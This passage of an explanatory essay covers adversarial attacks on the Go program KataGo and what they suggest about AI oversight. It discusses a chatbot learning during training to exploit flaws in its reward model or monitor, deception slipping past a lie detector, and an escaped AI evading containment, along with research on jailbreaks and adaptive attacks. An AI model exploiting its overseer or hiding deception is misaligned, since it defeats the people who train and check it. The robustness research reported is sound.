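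Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. Afterwards, he put more weight on the shortage of data and on poor generalisation. Self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups fairly well, but what the network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings. That explanation applies to both network designs.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, but their experiment cannot establish that, because their transformer also learned by self-play. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem. The transformer they tested received only a small fraction of KataGo's training.

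Another experiment suggests that self-play may not be the only cause. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2024) compared a purely convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They trained both on a million games between strong human players, then had them play FAR.AI's original adversary from 24 positions in which a ring was already on the board. The convolutional network lost 70 percent of these games and the mixed one 24 percent.

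So the design of the network does matter, at least against an old attack. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and every FAR.AI defence failed that test. The convolutional network lost even though it had learned from human games and not from self-play. Human games also contain very few large rings, so its losses fit a shortage of examples better than a fault specific to self-play. Ordinary bad play may account for some of the losses, though, because the networks were much weaker than KataGo.

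### The case that the repairs are working

Some of the evidence favours the defenders. Every fixed attack took little compute to defend against, and in the nine-round experiment finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find ways to produce them with less compute. Developers have corrected shared weaknesses in Go programs before. For example, many programs misread ladders, long zigzag chases across the board, until developers added specific countermeasures.

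Attacks have also come to require more compute. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days to train, compared with 2,223 for the original, and it won less often. But KataGo's own training compute had almost doubled in the meantime, so the attack's compute fell only slightly as a share of KataGo's, from about 10 percent to 9 by Tseng and colleagues' estimates. The 3,671 GPU-days also include training the earlier adversaries that the new one was built on. The last stage took only about 293 GPU-days, so an attacker who already has a working adversary can adapt it to a repaired KataGo with fairly little compute.

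A human also needs much less preparation than KataGo did to defend against the ring attacks. The enclosed group has few liberties, and even an amateur can see that capturing it first would save the ring. Tseng and colleagues judge that amateurs would get this right almost every time. By then, KataGo had trained on many examples of the problem but could still lose to a new version of it.

### Where the exploit stands in 2026

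KataGo's developers continued training to fix blind spots through 2025. On *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained networks, they warn that one network from late 2024 may therefore lack the newest fixes. They also say that Go networks are already unusually weak in fights involving very large groups, and that very small networks may be even weaker.

The software's release notes, up to KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) in May, mention no fix for rings, but a fix could have come in new networks, which the developers publish separately. The May release added experimental support for training transformers, and KataGo released transformer networks in the summer. According to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the online Go analysis service AI Sensei, these networks play significantly better with the same amount of search and make fewer misreads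 in complicated fights.

Nobody seems to have published an attack on the 2026 networks, and the newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. Training a new adversary against the 2026 networks would test transformers much better than FAR.AI did, because these networks are far stronger than the lightly trained program FAR.AI used.

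## Whether the result carries over to reward models and chatbots

Losing a game of Go does no damage, but FAR.AI's researchers studied Go programs to learn about systems whose failures would matter, in particular AI systems that train or check other AI systems.

### The argument about AI overseers

Chatbot developers can't have people grade every answer a model produces during training. They collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In an essay from March 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI calls the reward model a "helper" and the chatbot the "main system". The essay's argument has three steps:

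1. KataGo is far stronger than any human at a game in which withstanding an opponent is the whole aim, and a weak adversary can still beat it. Capability therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, and other AI systems are probably exploitable too.
2. Most proposals for making AI do what people want use a helper to train or check the main system.
3. Training rewards the main system for scoring well with the helper. If exploiting a flaw in the helper earns a higher score than doing the task, training will push the main system towards the flaw.

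Ordinary training keeps whatever raises the score, so it can find a flaw in the helper by trial and error, even if the main system doesn't intend to exploit it. The essay rates several training methods by how well the main system could exploit its helper and how much it would gain. FAR.AI describes the ratings as subjective.

| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
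| A reward model scores the main system's outputs | Medium | High | High |
| AI helpers assist people in judging outputs too complex to judge alone (scalable oversight) | Medium | High | High |
| The main system imitates examples of good behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Copies of an imitating system work together on harder questions | High | Low | Medium |
| The helper audits the main system but doesn't train it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

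Imitation is among the safest training methods because the main system gains little by fooling anyone, but it produces only about human-level performance, so developers who want better performance have to use a riskier method.

FAR.AI gave a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms society, 45 percent that they would solve it afterwards, and 35 percent that they never would. It counted robustness as solved if attackers had no practical way to cause a catastrophe, even if they could still cheat a system out of some resources. Because FAR.AI thought researchers were unlikely to meet even this low standard in time, it was most interested in "fault-tolerant" methods, which would work even if the helper AI had flaws.

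Only the first step of the argument depends on Go. Researchers already knew that less capable systems were easy to fool, so the Go result is mainly evidence against the hope that reward models will become robust as they become more capable.

### Whether a flawed reward model is dangerous or just expensive

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted that reward models have exploitable flaws but denied that this makes RLHF unsafe. He and Adam Gleave argued about it in two LessWrong threads in 2023.

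Greenblatt pointed out that developers keep collecting human judgements while the chatbot trains. If the chatbot learns to exploit the reward model, people see some of the resulting answers and mark them down, the developers update the reward model, and that exploit stops working. The reward model will still have other flaws, but it only needs to be accurate about the kinds of answers the chatbot currently gives. Developers also commonly penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, which limits how far it can exploit any flaw. On this view, poor robustness means developers need more human feedback. Greenblatt thought the amount needed was manageable and falling as models improved.

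Gleave conceded much of this. For ordinary RLHF, he agreed that the problem amounts to how much data training needs. At worst, the chatbot would jump from one exploit to the next and never settle, which would make it "useless, but probably not that dangerous".

But he thought the extra data could be enormous. Suppose that exploits vary in 20 yes-or-no features. About 20 corrections might be enough if the reward model learns the right general lesson from each one, but if people have to correct most combinations separately, they might need about a million. Gleave said that in that case developers might as well drop the reward model and have people supply the training signal directly. Greenblatt noted that a newly published method, Direct Preference Optimization, already trained a chatbot on human preferences without a separate reward model.

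Greenblatt and Gleave disagreed more sharply about tasks that people can't judge. Greenblatt's correction loop needs a person who recognises a bad answer. If the work is too complex for that, developers have to rely on AI helpers, and an exploit that fools the helpers may go uncorrected. Greenblatt believed that a similar argument also covers schemes that rely on AI helpers. Gleave thought the best case for that view was that a helper might learn to answer "I don't know" when an input looks suspicious, and the scheme could then handle that input in another way. He thought this would be hard, though probably easier than making the helper fully robust.

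They also disagreed about what happens to a chatbot that has been rewarded for an exploit. Greenblatt expected it to be somewhat less useful, and expected companies to fix the problem early because it would cost them money. Gleave worried that the rewards could strengthen some part of the system that works against its users. Later corrections might remove that part or train it to hide better. He suggested rolling the chatbot back to an earlier version whenever people find an exploit, then repeating the training with a corrected reward model, so that the final chatbot is never rewarded for the exploit. The extra cost of retraining would also measure how much the lack of robustness matters.

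New attacks kept appearing in FAR.AI's later experiment, which ran nine rounds of attack and defence and resembles Greenblatt's loop. This supports Gleave's doubt that repeated correction would ever produce a robust reward model, but Greenblatt never claimed that it would. He needed the reward model to hold up only until the next batch of human feedback, and the Go experiments didn't test whether holding up that long is enough to produce a good chatbot.

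In June 2026, FAR.AI reported a more direct test of an AI overseer, in which a lie detector helped supervise the training of Llama and Qwen language models of various sizes. Larger models ended up with less undetected deception, and the method worked without trusted human labellers, but only if the detector had trained on the kind of material used in the later training. The result is encouraging for AI oversight of familiar tasks, but it doesn't resolve Gleave's worry about unfamiliar ones, since a main system that outperforms people is likely to produce outputs unlike anything in the overseer's training data.

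### Why a fixed model favours its attackers

Gleave said in the second thread that the team had nearly missed the cyclic exploit. After they patched the pass exploit, their new adversary made so little progress that they considered stopping the run. They let it continue because some GPUs were idle, and a few days later the adversary's win rate suddenly rose.

One commenter found it exciting that an amateur could defeat a seemingly overwhelming opponent. Another commenter, Gwern, thought the result was bad news for safety because the exploit was so hard to find and so easy to use. A model can pass every test its developers think of, and then anyone who learns the trick can defeat it.

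An attacker has the advantage against a model that stays the same and is widely available. The attacker can practise on a copy or send queries through the company's public service, where they are hard to spot among billions of others. The defender has to find every flaw, because one successful attack may be enough. A company could run several different models so that no single exploit works on all of them, but it would have to pay to train and align each one.

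Gwern argued that an AI system that had escaped human control would be a harder target, because it could keep training new versions of itself and wouldn't give people copies to practise attacking. The well-behaved models that companies deploy would then be more vulnerable to attack than the rogue systems they might have to help contain.

Another commenter thought people could have found the ring trick without a computer search, estimating that a hundred good players testing a thousand ideas might have needed ten weeks. Gwern doubted this because enthusiasts had played with strong open-source programs for about six years without finding the trick. Gwern also argued that people tend to look for flaws in the same places, while automated tools regularly find bugs that human reviewers have overlooked for decades, and that even a successful human search would have found one exploit and missed the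 others.

Gwern also described exploits as highly specific to one model, because FAR.AI's adversary won so few games against other programs. But human players used the ring trick successfully on several programs, so attackers are in a stronger position than he supposed.

On the other hand, a company that hosts a chatbot can watch for attacks, ban users and repair flaws, so the chatbot is less of a fixed target than the KataGo networks in FAR.AI's experiments. The company loses these options once it publishes a model's weights, so Gwern's argument is strongest for open-weight models. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute finds such models particularly hard to protect, because users can disable the safeguards and the developer can't fix copies it no longer controls.

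### "A curiosity at best"

Before the project began, about half the people who advised Gleave thought he was extremely unlikely to find a serious weakness in a superhuman Go program. The other half thought such weaknesses obviously existed and saw no point in demonstrating one. He later wished he had surveyed them, since either group could call the outcome uninformative in hindsight. He had expected weaknesses to exist but had been unsure how easy they would be to find, and the results convinced him that robustness improves less with scale than he had thought.

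Commenters in the thread were divided in the same way. One who had helped to exploit AlphaZero at connect-four in 2018 found the Go results impressive but unsurprising, and wondered when such failures would matter. Another called them "a curiosity at best", arguing that the exploit depended on a weakness of one type of neural network and that new training would almost certainly remove it.

A commenter in the thread suggested that the two sides were talking past each other. Developers might well fix the ring problem and never see another flaw because few people have a reason to look, but that would not show that no others exist. The commenter doubted that the sceptic would bet at odds of 1,000 to 1 against finding new flaws if researchers searched for 50 person-years. People on the other side saw Go only as an example of how deep learning systems fail, and some of those systems will do work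 where failure is serious.

The respondent then asked sceptics to name systems that would not have such weaknesses, preferably ones that researchers could test before anyone builds a superintelligent AI. The respondent also suggested that many people in 2015 would have predicted that attacks on image classifiers would not work on game-playing agents, or on Go programs far above human level. The sceptic answered that they had been commenting only on this one exploit, not making a general claim.

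The evidence so far counts against even the narrow claim. By 2024, neither extra training nor a different type of network had removed the ring problem, and the gift attack had exposed another weakness. KataGo's 2026 networks may have fixed the ring problem, but much later than the sceptic seemed to expect.

Two computer scientists who had not worked on the Go papers commented on the 2024 results in Scientific American. Stephen Casper of MIT called them some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models behave reliably as intended. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign said they left major uncertainty about how to build AI agents that people can trust. He was more cautious about whether people will keep important advantages over AI. He thought the main lesson was that researchers don't fully understand the systems they build.

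In the same article, Gleave said that if his team couldn't fix the problem in a domain as simple as Go, he saw little prospect of fixing "jailbreaks" in the near term. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a chatbot to give harmful information it was trained to withhold.

### What happened with language models

FAR.AI tested directly whether larger language models resist attack better. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked models with about 8 million to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns. Most of the tests used classifiers, which sort text into one of two categories. Two of the tasks drew on people's comparisons of how helpful or harmless chatbot answers were, the kind of data developers use to train reward models.

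Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. In one family of models judging whether film reviews were positive, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. In spam detection, however, one model was easier to attack than another despite being over 50 times its size. In a newer family of models, size seemed to help on the harmlessness task but not clearly on the helpfulness one.

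Training on attacks helped much more. On several tasks, five rounds of it reduced the attacker's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same resistance, and they resisted slightly altered attacks better. No model reliably resisted an attack that differed more from those in training, much as KataGo failed against new kinds of rings.

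Howe and colleagues also found that the computation an attacker needs to keep the same success rate grows roughly as *D* to the power *s*, where *D* is the computation used for defensive training. The measured value of *s* was below 1 at every model size, so an attacker could match a doubling of *D* with less than double the computation. But larger models also took more computation to attack. If that trend continues, defenders of sufficiently large models could eventually have the advantage. This is the most hopeful finding for defenders, though it extrapolates from small models and a few fixed types of attack.

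Tests of finished chatbots gave similar results. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science exam with how well they withstood attackers in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, notes that more capable models did tend to be slightly more robust. He had once heard people predict that smarter models would understand the situation and refuse, but he has not seen evidence that this is the main source of improvement.

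The improvement is large in some areas. The institute's experts tested two leading systems released six months apart and needed about 40 times as much effort to defeat the later one's safeguards against biological misuse. Davies credits deliberate investment by companies in measures such as extra training and separate AI classifiers that detect harmful conversations. Safeguards against other kinds of harmful request are often still much easier to defeat. The institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to its report, which covers models released up to October 2025.

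KataGo's first repair looked strong because its designers had tested it only against old or weak attacks, and many safeguards looked better than they were for the same reason. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and defeated most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded against most of them in the original tests.

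*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) concludes from this and a similar test of eight defences that strengthening a single detector brings diminishing returns. It recommends combining detectors that work in different ways, so that an attacker has to fool all of them at once. Gleave's view had also become more qualified by July 2025. He wrote on his social media account, gleave.me (2025), that the best-defended language models can be hard even for experts to exploit, and that developers often weaken the defences to keep their products fast.

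So Gleave was right in 2024 that jailbreaks would be hard to eliminate, but companies have made some of them take far more effort. The evidence also supports FAR.AI's broader claim that robustness takes separate work. It is weaker evidence about reward models, because a jailbreak is a person's attack on a chatbot, whereas FAR.AI's argument is about a chatbot learning during training to exploit flaws in the model that oversees it. Jailbreaks are most relevant to that argument where companies use one AI system to monitor another. The UK institute warns that a more capable model can be easier to misuse if its monitor is weaker than it is.

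### The AI winter that didn't come

The commenter who had found the Go result exciting also thought it could make an "AI winter", a period of stalled progress and lost interest, more likely in the coming years than a rapid takeoff. This would follow, in the commenter's view, if Go programs lacked the understanding they seemed to have and researchers had overestimated their own understanding of such systems.

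In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

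The forecast failed because it treated a flaw in worst-case performance as a limit on what AI can achieve. A mathematician can try a model many times, check the proofs and keep the one that works. Nobody is steering the model towards its mistakes, and a hundred failed attempts waste only time and money. A reward model or a safety monitor lacks these protections, because whatever is exploiting it may need only one kind of mistake.

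Current models are also less consistent than their best results suggest, even without an attacker. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, but no opponent was adapting them to a particular model's weaknesses, and an attacker who did so could expect to find lower accuracy.
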